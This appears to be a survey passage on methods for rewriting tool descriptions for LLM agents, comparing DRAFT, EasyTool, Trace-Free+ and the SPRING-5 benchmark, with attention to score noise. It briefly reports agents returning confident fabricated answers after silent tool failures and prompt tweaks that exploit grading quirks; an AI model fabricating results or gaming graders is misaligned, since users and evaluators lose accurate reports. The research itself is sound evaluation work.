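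DRAFT provides the best test of whether documentation revised by one model also helps others. GPT-4o revised the documentation from its own trial calls, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B then used it. Compared with the original text plus backtracking, the revised version raised their scores on film requests by 14, 12 and 12 points respectively, and on ToolBench by 10, 10 and 11. Qu and colleagues also had Llama-3-70B revise the film documentation, and its version helped all three models too, though less than GPT-4o's did. They suggest that the models need similar information because they have similar designs and training data.

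Three models of about the same age are a narrow sample, and the measure covers only tool choice. The evidence that different agents need different text is weaker, though. DocsChisel assumes they do, but its experiments don't test one agent's documentation on another, and chance could explain much of the variation between models in the field study behind it.

Whether learned documentation helps other agents probably depends on what the optimiser has learned. Every agent needs to be told that a parameter is now called `from`, or that a tool can't search a single day. But how much to write, and whether to include a usage example, may depend on the model. A provider could account for this by scoring each version with several agents. Ravichandran and colleagues define an objective that averages over a population of agents as well as tasks, but the traces in their customer-service experiment all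 came from GPT-4.1.

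## Rewriting descriptions without running the tool

DRAFT, Play2Prompt and the other methods in the previous section need either calls to the tool or records of earlier calls. A provider about to launch a payments tool has no records yet and can't safely make trial calls, because they could move real money. Once logs exist, they may contain customer data that the provider isn't free to reuse. The provider still has the tool's name, schema and existing description, and a language model trained on text about many other tools.

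### Shortening documentation to a template

EasyTool, an early method of this kind, aimed to make documentation shorter and more uniform. In *EASYTOOL*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024) found that ToolBench's documents averaged about 2,530 tokens per tool and included a lot of clutter, such as web addresses and ID numbers.

ChatGPT does the rewriting in two steps. It first fills in a fixed template with the tool's name, its general purpose and one line for each of its functions. It then lists the parameters and makes up a short scenario with sample values, such as looking up an eBay product in Germany. In the original method, Yuan and colleagues also ran the tools to confirm that the sample values worked, but the rewriting itself needs only the text.

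The new ToolBench text averaged 748 tokens, 70% fewer than the original. But the original descriptions and parameters alone averaged 744 tokens, so a developer could shorten the text about as much by deleting everything else. The table shows the percentage of difficult ToolBench requests that the models answered successfully, as judged by GPT-4. In both conditions, the models could backtrack and try other sequences of calls.

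| Model | Original documentation | EasyTool's text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.0 | 37.3 |

These were very large gains for 2023 models. Yuan and colleagues attribute the two zeros to a lack of training in the tool-call format, so the small models may have benefited mainly from a layout they could follow.

The original documentation for a set of arithmetic tools gave little more than names and call formats. ChatGPT wrote descriptions from these, and its accuracy on multi-step problems rose to 48.53%, from 41.17% with worked examples in the prompt. It could do this because what a function called `multiply` does is common knowledge, but it would have no such basis for describing a particular company's `reconcile_v2`.

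Shortening can also remove facts that an agent needs. The original documentation for the eBay tool lists the countries the tool accepts, which don't include Spain. A shortened version that Yuan and colleagues showed to annotators describes the `country` parameter only as a "Valid country to return offers for." An agent asked for prices in Spain couldn't tell from this description that `spain` is invalid. Three annotators checked 100 of EasyTool's tool descriptions and found them accurate, but an accurate description can still omit the list of countries.

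### Compressing schemas by rule

More recent work on compression often uses fixed rules instead of a model. *TSCG* (Sakizli, 2026) presents a program that converts schemas from JSON, their usual format, into compact text. On 100 tasks with a catalogue of 43 tools, the program raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 90.0% to 95.0% and halved the number of tokens.

Other models responded differently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 91.6% on the same tasks, but it reached 98.2% with the full schemas pasted in as plain text, so the change of format helped this model and the compression hurt it. Qwen3-14B lost 5 to 9 points with full compression and gained an average of 4.4 with a milder setting that only removed filler words. Only 9 of Sakizli's 107 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

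General-purpose prompt compressors work poorly on tool documentation. Yuan and colleagues tried LLMLingua, which deletes words it rates as unimportant, and it cut pieces out of function and parameter names that the agent has to reproduce exactly. When Sakizli applied LLMLingua's successor to schemas, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 93.3% for the rule-based program, which also saved more tokens.

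*SkillReducer* (2026) shortens agents' skill files. It cut one skill's description from 87 tokens to 32, mostly by removing a list of trigger phrases, because the model that routes requests to skills could infer them from the remaining keywords. A developer can test such a cut without running any tool, by checking whether requests still reach the right skill.

None of these compressors can supply a fact that the original text lacks.

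### Training a writer on other tools

In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) also try to fill the gaps. They classified original descriptions of public APIs and found that only 3.3% explained when to use the tool or when not to, and only 9.9% stated any constraint on a parameter's values. Each of the five kinds of information they looked for appeared in fewer than 12% of the descriptions. If most descriptions lack the same things, a model that learns from tools agents have used might be able to improve the description of a tool that nobody has called.

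Their method, Trace-Free+, needs traces only for training. An agent first called the APIs in ToolBench to find those that worked, which left 5,576 tools. The researchers set aside the 4,585 that appear in their main test and trained on the other 991. A model wrote 2,189 requests for the training tools, and an agent attempted them. Most requests needed about three tools in a particular order.

The researchers then produced a target description for each training tool. A model rewrote the original text according to general guidelines, which began as Anthropic's published advice. A second procedure compared failed traces with the correct sequence of tools and extracted rules, such as which formats a tool accepts. The target description was the rewritten text with the relevant rules added.

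Finally, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to write these targets. If *d* is the original description, *s* the schema, *h* a summary of the traces and *d*′ the target, fine-tuning of this kind adjusts the writer's weights *φ* to minimise

*L*(*φ*) = −Σ log *p*(*d*′ | *d*, *s*, *h*; *φ*),

where the sum runs over the training examples. In some examples *h* is blank, although the target stays the same. In the first stage of training, 10% of the examples had no trace summary, and in the second stage 90% had none. The writer therefore first learns which failures lead to which sentences, and then has to produce similar sentences without seeing any failures. This gradual shift is called curriculum learning.

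For a new tool, the writer receives only the name, the schema and the old description, and changes only the description. Keeping the schema fixed prevents the writer from inventing a parameter. However, some schemas in the main test were originally wrong, and an agent corrected them by calling the tools before the experiment began. Schemas can't be corrected this way for a new tool that nobody can call.

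### Results on unfamiliar tools

The table gives the percentage of requests for which GPT-4.1 got every step right. A step counts as right if the agent picks the correct tool and the call runs. After each step, the researchers supplied the result of the correct call, so a mistake in one step didn't affect the next.

| Description | StableToolBench, one tool | StableToolBench, several tools | TMDB (films) | Spotify (music) |
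|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.2 | 33.5 | 49.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten from guidelines | 61.6 | 41.5 | 58.0 | 45.7 |
| Writer trained without traces | 59.0 | 44.1 | 57.7 | 44.7 |
| Trace-Free+ | 60.7 | 47.4 | 74.9 | 49.3 |

(The 47.4 is the average of the three groups of requests in Guo and colleagues' breakdown. Their text gives 44.6, which doesn't match it.)

Trace-Free+ helped most with requests that needed several tools. For requests that needed only one, prompting a model with good guidelines worked slightly better, though no method helped much. Guo and colleagues recommend the simpler prompting approach for small catalogues and simple requests.

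The film and music APIs in the RestBench benchmark test the curriculum better than StableToolBench does, because the researchers had compared mixtures of training examples on StableToolBench itself. On film requests, the writer trained with traces beat the one trained without them by 17 points. On music requests, the difference was under five points, or two to three of the 57 requests.

EasyTool had mixed results in the same experiments. On StableToolBench, the agent did worse with EasyTool's descriptions than with the originals, completing 67.4% of steps rather than 73.0% in one group of single-tool requests, and 41.4% rather than 50.7% in the hardest group. Guo and colleagues suggest that EasyTool's prompts suited older models. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the same agent EasyTool beat the original text on films (52.5% of requests) and music (43.2%). Its effect seems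 to depend on what the original documentation contains and what the template drops.

On the Berkeley leaderboard, Trace-Free+ raised the scores of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The gains are small, perhaps because each request came with only 1.5 to 3 tools on average. But all three models, each from a different company, improved in both parts of the test with the same descriptions, which a much smaller model had written.

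The largest reported gains came with bigger catalogues. Guo and colleagues added up to about 150 tools to the StableToolBench requests that need several tools, and this time ran whichever tool the agent chose. Across catalogue sizes, Trace-Free+ improved success by an average of 60.89% over the original text, and success fell 29.23% less as the catalogue grew. Both figures are relative changes, not percentage points. Nine tenths of the added tools were chosen at random from other subject areas, and an agent can rule those out more easily than similar tools.

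They also combined better descriptions with a better-trained agent, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the agent this time. These are the percentages of requests completed:

| Agent and description | StableToolBench | RestBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent, original text | 37.4 | 54.1 |
| Untrained agent, Trace-Free+ | 40.1 | 62.1 |
| Fine-tuned agent, original text | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| Fine-tuned agent, Trace-Free+ | 41.8 | 62.9 |

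Fine-tuning the agent on ToolBench tools helped with similar tools but barely helped on RestBench, where the new descriptions still added about eight points. With the original descriptions, this small model scored 54.1% on RestBench, oddly higher than the 42.2% average of GPT-4.1's two scores in the earlier table, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

### One description before and after

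The racing game Trackmania has an API tool that returns a player's trophies. The tool's original description is "Get the trophy info of a player." According to the parameter notes, `limit` defaults to 50 and `page` starts at 0. Trace-Free+ added the following statements, some of which the original text supports much better than others.

| Added statement | Support in the original text |
|---|---|
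| Do not use the tool for general player statistics | Follows from the tool's purpose |
| `page` must be a non-negative integer | Likely, since the default is 0 |
| `player_id` must come from the `/players` endpoint | A sensible order of calls, but the original names no such endpoint |
| `limit` must be between 1 and 100, and the server rejects other values | None |

The first two are useful, and a careful reader could have written them. The third could keep an agent from inventing an ID, if the endpoint exists. The last states a guess as fact, though it may be right, since many APIs cap results at 100.

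If Trackmania actually allows 500 trophies per call, an agent that needs 500 would only make four unnecessary calls. But if the real maximum is 50 and the server shortens longer lists without warning, an agent that asks for 100 gets 50 and may conclude that the player has no more. The original description would have led it to use the safe default.

In a second example, the new description contradicts the original. The original documentation for Walk Score, which rates how walkable an address is, specifies a "URL encoded address", meaning one with spaces and symbols replaced by codes. The new description says the address must not be encoded. That may be right if the client software encodes it automatically, but checking would require calling the API or reading the code. The rewrite also replaced the permitted values of `format`, which somebody had apparently copied from a film API, with `json`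 or an empty value. This looks like a real repair, but Walk Score's API is public, so the model may have remembered the correct values from its original training.

The same doubt applies to the benchmarks. Their tools were new to the writer's fine-tuning, but Qwen could have been trained earlier on the public documentation for the film and music services. That can't explain all of the gain, because the writer trained from the same model without traces did much worse on films. Still, none of these tests shows how the method would perform on a company's private tools.

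### Rules without evidence

For a new tool, the writer's output depends only on *d* and *s*, so like an agent making its first call, it can't distinguish two tools that have the same text but different code. If one server allows 100 results and the other 500, any definite maximum it states for both will be wrong for at least one of them. A summary of traces could distinguish them, because traces depend on the code. Without that summary, the writer can at best state the most common convention, which will be wrong for every tool that doesn't follow it.

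The training may even encourage guessing. Some targets include rules that the researchers found only by examining failures. When such a target is paired with a blank trace summary, the writer learns to state a specific rule without evidence for it in its input. The prompt also instructs the writer to explain each parameter's constraints and warn of likely validation errors. It forbids inventing other APIs, but not inventing constraints.

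Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the writer may make up value ranges that the server doesn't enforce, but they did not measure how often this happens. They report that 94.2% of its descriptions state parameter constraints, but that figure includes constraints that are false. Their success measure is also a weak check, because an invented maximum of 100 seldom makes a call fail, and a call that runs but returns too little counts as a success.

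A provider could limit the damage by having a second model compare the new text with the old and mark every restriction that the original does not support. A person who knows the tool could then confirm or delete the marked sentences, which takes much less time than writing a description. Restrictions that nobody can confirm could stay as advice, such as "start with 50 results", without the claim that the server rejects anything else.

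Review of this kind removes false rules but doesn't find missing ones. In a simulated shop that researchers use to test customer-service agents, every order number starts with "#", and the lookup tool's description includes a warning about this. Without that warning, a writer who saw only the order-number parameter would have no reason to mention the symbol. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a weak model failed all three attempts on each of three codebases until a description supplied a requirement that the code did not reveal. The model then succeeded every time. A description that only restated what the code already showed made no difference.

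An agent already has the schema, so a writer working only from that schema can spell out its implications but can't reveal an unusual convention that the schema omits. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) tested tools whose documentation lacked such conventions. A version of EasyTool that used only the schema recovered 1.0% of the possible improvement.

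## A test of documentation repair on twenty tools with planted defects

The papers on EasyTool, DRAFT and similar methods used different tools and measures in their tests, so their published gains are hard to compare. Huang, who works at Railtown AI, built SPRING-5 to run several approaches on the same 20 tools, each with one planted defect in its documentation.

### One missing rule per tool

Every tool has working code, an answer key, a correct description written by hand, and a degraded description that leaves out a rule the agent needs. For example, `regional_index` searches documents by region, and its code rejects any region the user isn't entitled to search. The degraded description reads only "Search the regional document index for a region." Nine of the 20 defects concern the meaning of a result, five a dependency between parameters, four the form of a value, and two a limit on the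 tool's use.

Huang chose the tools from a hundred candidates and kept rules that a competent engineer would be unlikely to guess. One early candidate required both a start and an end date, but the agent followed that rule without documentation. Two other engineers reviewed the final set.

Half of the 344 tasks are for learning and half are for scoring. A method can rewrite a tool's text but can't add, remove or rename parameters. The agent in most runs was GPT-5.6-luna at a low reasoning setting. Huang also used GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model, at a medium setting.

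### What the cost index counts

SPRING-5 scores a description by the number of tool calls that agents need when they use it:

cost index = charged calls / ideal calls.

The ideal number is what a correct solver needs, so a perfect score is 1. For a correct answer, Huang charges the calls the agent actually made. For a wrong answer, the charge is always 25 calls, the most an agent may make on one task. A method's result is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

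gap closed = (baseline index − method's index) / (baseline index − 1).

The baseline is the index with the degraded text. In one run, it was 13.35, and a single rewrite based on all the training traces lowered it to 9.16. The rewrite therefore closed

(13.35 − 9.16) / (13.35 − 1) = 4.19 / 12.35 ≈ 34% of the gap.

The index mostly tracks how many tasks agents complete, because each wrong answer counts as 25 calls, however many the agent made. In SPRING-5, wrong answers account for 93 to 97% of all counted calls. An index of 13 therefore does not mean that agents made 13 calls where one would do. Suppose a tool has ten tasks that each need one call, and the agent gets five right in one call each and five wrong. The index is (5 × 1 + 5 × 25) / 10 = 13. If the agent had taken three calls for each correct answer, the index would be 14. If it had answered one more task correctly in one call, the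 index would be 10.6. Huang acknowledges that wrong answers dominate the index but defends the fixed count, because counting only the calls made would reward an agent for giving up early.

A second measure covers only the 60 tasks that agents solved with every method's text. On these, agents needed 1.43 calls per correct answer with the degraded text and 1.02 with the correct text. Huang argues for measuring efficiency partly because accuracy scores miss wasted calls. On these tasks, which were probably among the easier ones, the waste was less than half a call per answer, so wrong answers were by far the bigger problem.

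The correct text sets the upper limit for the repair methods, and Huang checked that agents could reach that limit. In the run above, the correct text closed 98.4% of the gap. Huang did not use an earlier dataset, SPRING-2, to compare methods because it failed this check. Its supposedly perfect text closed only 37% of the gap, while one of the methods under test closed 58%.

### Wrong answers without a warning

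With the degraded text, luna attempted tasks 2,644 times and got 1,597 wrong. Of these, 857 (54%) were silent failures, with no rejected call, refusal or retry. Of sol's 303 wrong attempts, 153 (50%) were silent. Huang had expected 13 of the tools to fail silently, but six of them mostly failed visibly, and four tools outside that group mostly failed silently. The type of defect was therefore a poor predictor of whether anyone would notice it.

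Public APIs fail this way too. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 research APIs, and 11 returned a normal-looking result for at least one mistake. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, making the count 691 times too large in the worst case.

The researchers then changed one filter name in the documentation of nine public APIs. Seven open models gave wrong counts in 89.8% of runs on average, whereas they were correct in 92.1% of runs with the right name. Three GPT-5.6 models, including luna and sol, gave wrong counts in 57.8%. A program that rejected any parameter missing from the API's published list cut the open models' rate of wrong counts to 21.0%. The program could not help when the documentation had the right parameter but the wrong date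 format.

Warning the agent about a suspect result did little to prevent wrong answers. In a simulated test by Dip and colleagues, the open models' share of wrong answers fell only from 74.0% to 70.1% when the software added a warning that a count had failed a consistency check. When the software withheld the count, the share fell to 1.7%, but the agents mostly replied that they couldn't determine the number.

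Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, report lower rates. Across four agents, 6 to 26% of runs with an injected fault ended in a confident wrong answer. These are shares of all runs, and Luna's silent failures are 32% of all its attempts, but Huang's 54% is a share of wrong answers. Many of the injected faults were also obvious, such as denied access. When a tool returned only part of the data, the rate was 38.3%. For example, an agent might add up half the rows of a table and report revenue of $32,000 when the correct total is $48,750.

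More reasoning isn't a dependable remedy. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents fabricated answers 8.3 points more often when they could not reason step by step. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families.

### Five methods on the same tools

The next table gives Huang's main comparison, with luna as the agent. To calculate the intervals, Huang repeatedly drew 20 tools at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recomputed the score. The last column gives the tokens each method used for learning.

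| Method | Evidence | Gap closed | 95% interval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of EasyTool | Schema only | 1.0% | −10.3 to 12.3% | 12,000 |
| Version of DRAFT | Its own trial calls | 10.4% | −1.4 to 25.6% | 146,000 |
| Online loop | One trace per review | 12.9% | −2.8 to 32.6% | 222,000 |
| Single rewrite | All training traces | 32.9% | 14.4 to 55.0% | 156,000 |
| Rewrites with labels | All training traces, marked right or wrong | 58.2% | 35.2 to 79.5% | 475,000 |

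The first three intervals include zero, so those methods may not have helped, and the data are not enough to rank them. The single rewrite clearly did better than the version of DRAFT, by 22.5 points (interval 6.3 to 43.3).

EasyTool's score follows almost directly from Huang choosing rules that the schema doesn't reveal. Real documentation also has gaps that a good guess can fill, and a method like EasyTool should do better on those. DRAFT can call the tool, but if the call returns a plausible number, DRAFT has no correct answer to compare it with.

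Huang wrote new versions of both methods so that all five could edit the same parts of the documentation. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't replicate the original systems, so a low score may be partly due to Huang's version.

The labels in the last row mark which of the agent's answers were wrong. Few developers have such labels for real traffic, so Huang treats the 58.2% as an upper bound rather than the result of a competing method. The labelled method also revised its text over several rounds, so the labels may not account for all of the extra 25 points. Even with labels and repeated revision, it recovered much less than the hand-written text did.

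### More traces, and not the single rewrite itself

Unlike the online loop, the single rewrite handled all the evidence at once, and it also had much more evidence. Huang separated the effects of these two differences by limiting how many traces the rewrite could use.

| Method | Traces read, all tools together | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Online loop | 23 | 10.6% |
| Single rewrite | 20 | 14.2% |
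| Single rewrite | 60 | 24.9% |
| Single rewrite (second run) | 100 | 29.3% |
| Single rewrite | 172 | 34.0% |

The rewrite scored about 23 points higher than the loop when it used all 172 traces, and 3.6 points higher (interval −9.8 to 16.3) when it used 20. Most of the lead therefore came from reading more traces, although writing everything at once may still help somewhat.

The loop could have read up to 60 traces, but it started a review only after an error or a retry. A silent failure produces neither, so the loop never examined the most common kind of wrong answer. Huang also tried using a language model as a judge to decide when to start a review, but this made no clear difference. In two runs the loop closed 10.8% and 14.4% of the gap with the judge, and 11.4% and 13.6% without it.

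Testing a rewrite before adopting it also reduced the improvement. Huang held back 30% of the training tasks to compare the new text with the old, which left the writer with 109 traces. The rewrite then closed 25.5% of the gap, 8.5 percentage points less than without the test. Since 100 traces without a test gave 29.3%, some of the difference probably came from the writer having fewer traces. A provider may still prefer the test because it can block a harmful rewrite, and an average gain doesn't show the value of that protection.

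In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, a 2026 Microsoft study, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues revised the descriptions an assistant uses to decide which of its skills should handle a request. On ToolBench, one rewrite raised the F1 score by 4.45 points, and up to ten rounds of revision raised it by 4.65. The amount of evidence hardly mattered, since using 5, 10 or 20 examples of each kind per tool changed the result by less than half a point. A few misdirected requests may be enough to show that two descriptions overlap, whereas a hidden rule appears only in traces where it affects the outcome. In both studies, repeated revision added little when a single rewrite had all the evidence.

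SPRING-5's tools also never change, which favours the single rewrite. If a tool changed while traces were accumulating, a single rewrite might mix old and new behaviour, whereas an online loop would at least process the traces in order. Huang expects that the single rewrite's lead could then shrink or reverse, but has not tested this.

### Scoring the same text twice

An agent can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so a description's score varies even when nobody edits it. Huang measured this by comparing repeated runs with identical text. For a single tool, 95% of the ratios between two scores fell between 0.64 and 1.56 with luna, and between 0.71 and 1.41 with sol. With luna, a tool that has an index of 10 in one run could have 6.4 or 15.6 in the next.

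If a fall of at least 10% counts as an improvement and a rise of 5% counts as harm, 11.9% of luna's comparisons between identical texts would show a false improvement and another 19.0% would show false harm. Huang's first estimate of this noise was too low because it used only tools whose text no method had edited. For sol, these were 11 unusually stable tools, and the estimated rate of false improvements was zero. The rate measured directly was 9.2%.

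Much of this noise cancels out across 20 tools. In the five runs Huang made with luna to test different catalogue sizes, the baseline index stayed between 13.3 and 13.8, so chance variation in scoring can't explain a fall to 9.16. Showing that a rewrite helped one tool would take many more runs. Twenty tools are also too few to separate methods of similar quality. Huang calculated that if one method's cost were truly lower by 0.20 as a ratio, a test of this size would detect the difference only 54% of the time.

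Small gains in other studies have the same problem. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 171 results from nine papers on methods that improve an agent by revising its prompts, skills or other material around the model. The new methods beat their best rivals by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results included an estimate of variance. When Zeng and colleagues repeated such experiments, a single score typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

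To detect a true difference of Δ points four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

*N* = 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × *s*²

runs of each method, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single run. For a difference of 3.4 points and a standard deviation of 4.1, that is 23 runs. Most of the surveyed papers relied on one.

Scores on other benchmarks vary at least as much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same software repairs, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one configuration of LiveMCPBench 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because a language model writes new grading criteria each time. They also found that experts disagreed with the official verdict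 on 40 of 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard.

Several of the gains from rewritten descriptions are small by these standards. Play2Prompt's new descriptions alone added as little as 1.3 points, and Trace-Free+ added 0.3 to 2.4 on the Berkeley leaderboard. Neither figure is convincing alone, but scores improved in all six comparisons across the two methods. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 64. The comparisons share tasks and descriptions, so chance agreement is more likely than that, but the agreement is still some evidence of a real gain. Results on a single function call probably also vary less than results on a long coding task. DRAFT's gains of 10 points or more on film requests and ToolBench are harder to attribute to chance.

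Noise can also mislead a method during learning if the method keeps whichever text scores best. On difficult command-line tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that comparing two texts on one trial each identified the better one 49.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, although some of the candidates were better.

Large gains need a different check because they may come from quirks in the grading. When a gain exceeded 3 points, Zeng and colleagues could usually reproduce most of it by adding one sentence to the original prompt, and that sentence typically exploited such a quirk. After they corrected the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

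### Four tools that sol could use without repair

On four of the 20 tools (`effective_access`, `invoice_total`, `price_history` and `shift_schedule`), sol had a cost index below 1.35 with the degraded text, while luna's ranged from 4.0 to 18.3. Repair can improve sol's results very little on these tools, so including them in an average makes every method look weaker. Huang recommends that researchers identify such tools and report them by name.

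The same description can therefore be a serious defect for one agent and harmless for another. A provider whose customers use cheap models still has a reason to fix it. Sol also ran at the higher reasoning setting, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the model itself. Sol still had trouble with the other 16 tools, but Huang didn't test a stronger model, and newer models may handle more of those tools without repair.

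### Two examples from other benchmarks

Because Huang planted the defects, SPRING-5 can't show how much repair would help with ordinary documentation. Huang looked for evidence in two existing benchmarks, but each lacked something necessary for the test.

The simulated shop from the previous section, whose order numbers start with "#", belongs to tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. If a customer asks about order W2611340, an agent that has read the lookup tool's warning about the "#" can add it and find the order in one call. Without the warning, the agent would probably send the number as the customer wrote it and find nothing.

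Huang deleted only the warning and its example, and the cost index rose from 1 to 17.4. If each task needs one call, that corresponds to about two wrong answers in three. The benchmark's original documentation was so good that the agent already made the ideal number of calls on all seven tools Huang tested, which left the repair methods nothing to improve.

The Berkeley leaderboard's documentation needs repair, but the part Huang used only compares calls with an answer key, without running them, so the cost index doesn't apply. One music lookup function has an integer parameter, `year`, whose description includes the instruction "Use 'dontcare' to include songs from any year". When a user asks for songs without naming a year, the model can't follow this instruction because an integer field doesn't accept text. It invents a year or sends 0, and the call doesn't match the answer key. The model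 should have omitted the parameter, which the key allows but the description doesn't mention.

This contradiction was common. Luna and sol both failed 121 of the queries that Huang had set aside for scoring, and 50 of those involved a value that the field couldn't hold. The models put such values in 721 of 3,577 text fields, which could hold them, but in none of the 1,897 integer, decimal or true-or-false fields. Unlike SPRING-5's hidden rules, this defect is visible in the schema, so even a method that never runs the tool could find it. Huang's online loop, with the judge deciding when to review, fixed only four of the 50.

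Over all the scored queries, that loop raised luna's accuracy by 3.4 points from 59.1%, with an interval of −0.4 to 7.4. Sol could already answer 62% of the queries from the original documentation, and luna got 94.5% of those right, which left little room for improvement. On the 98 hard queries, which sol could not answer, luna's correct answers rose from 2 to 7. Rewriting the documentation could not have fixed some of the rest. For one database function, the answer key required a `nickname` that the schema did not include.

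### An accurate sentence that sent calls to the wrong tool

In the main comparison, the agent saw one tool at a time. Huang also ran the online loop with catalogues of five and ten tools. The baseline index hardly changed, probably because most of the tools had little in common. The exceptions were `regional_index` and `capability_probe`, which Huang made identical except that only one returned an error message with a suggested next step.

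The loop replaced the one-line description of `regional_index` with a longer one, which stated that "the specified region must be entitled for the current principal" (the user or program making the request) and that the tool rejects unauthorized requests. The new description was accurate and supplied the missing rule, but it was now about permissions, and the name `capability_probe` suggests a tool that checks what a user can do. In three test runs, the agent made 27 of 1,612 calls to `capability_probe` when the task was for `regional_index`.

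That is under 2% of calls, but the rewritten description of a single tool caused all of them. In 2,064 sessions with the degraded or hand-written descriptions, the agent never called a wrong tool. The hand-written description contains the same rule, so a description can state it without making the agent confuse the tool with its neighbour. The loop did not check for wording that causes this confusion, because it tested each rewrite only on that tool's own tasks. On the Berkeley leaderboard, where similar functions are common, one rewrite lowered the share of queries in one group that reached the right function from 100% to 87.5%.

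One remedy is to revise neighbouring descriptions together, as Ghoshal and colleagues' JTPRO method does. On a catalogue of 500 tools, it changed 55 descriptions, mostly to distinguish similar tools such as `search` and `web_search`.

Editing both descriptions may not always be necessary. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the writer saw requests that had gone to the wrong tool, and editing the rival's description as well changed the gain by only 0.03 points. They warn that no wording helps when two skills are meant to handle the same requests. In other cases, a developer can catch the problem by putting the whole catalogue in the prompt and rerunning the neighbouring tools' requests as well as the repaired tool's own.
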